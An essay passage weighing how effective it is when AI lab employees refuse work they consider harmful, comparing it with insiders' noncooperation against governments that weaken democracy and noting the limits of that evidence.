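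In one encouraging case, a researcher at OpenAI said he had refused from his first day to work on anything he considered harmful, including making models more capable, and he kept his job. He thought his experience was unusual because he had a relaxed manager and was already known in the field. Like the male nurses in research on tokenism, he had standing that protected him. A new graduate who refused the same work might soon lose her job.

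Research on governments offers some support for refusal. In *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*, Pinckney and Trilling (2025) studied a random sample of periods in which elected governments were weakening democracy. They recorded the actions of resistance campaigns and of people inside four kinds of institution on which a government depends. Noncooperation by these insiders was particularly successful. *About Non-Cooperation*, a summary by the campaign group Free DC, reports that it succeeded about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for verbal protest. The summary counts 35 cases between 1991 and 2021.

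The study also found that quiet diplomacy and building relationships worked best for outside activists trying to win such insiders over. That supports the case for private conversations with lab staff over demonstrations outside their offices.

These results are correlations from a small number of cases. Many actions took place in the same country and shared its outcome, so even a long list of actions would give at most 35 independent tests. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Officials may refuse orders mainly when a government already looks weak, in which case refusal would often precede success without causing it. Verbal protest is safer, so people may use it more often in hopeless cases, which would lower its success rate.

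A lab is also a very different target from an elected government, which has to face voters and courts. An official who refuses an illegal order can point to a constitution, but a lab's executives usually have a legal right to train their next model, so an engineer who refuses to help may be breaking her contract. Success is easier to define in a country, where it can mean restoring the courts or holding a fair election, than in a lab, where even the dissenters disagree about what the company should do. But lab employees are much harder to replace than most officials, and they don't risk prison by refusing.

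Refusal works by withholding something the other side needs. Judges can do this because nobody else may sign their rulings. If an engineer won't write part of a training program, a colleague or an AI agent may write it the same day. Even a refusal to sign can fail if someone else signs instead, as happened when Allan McDonald refused to sign off on the Challenger launch. A tester's refusal to sign would be much harder to get around if the lab's rules barred anyone else from signing in her place.
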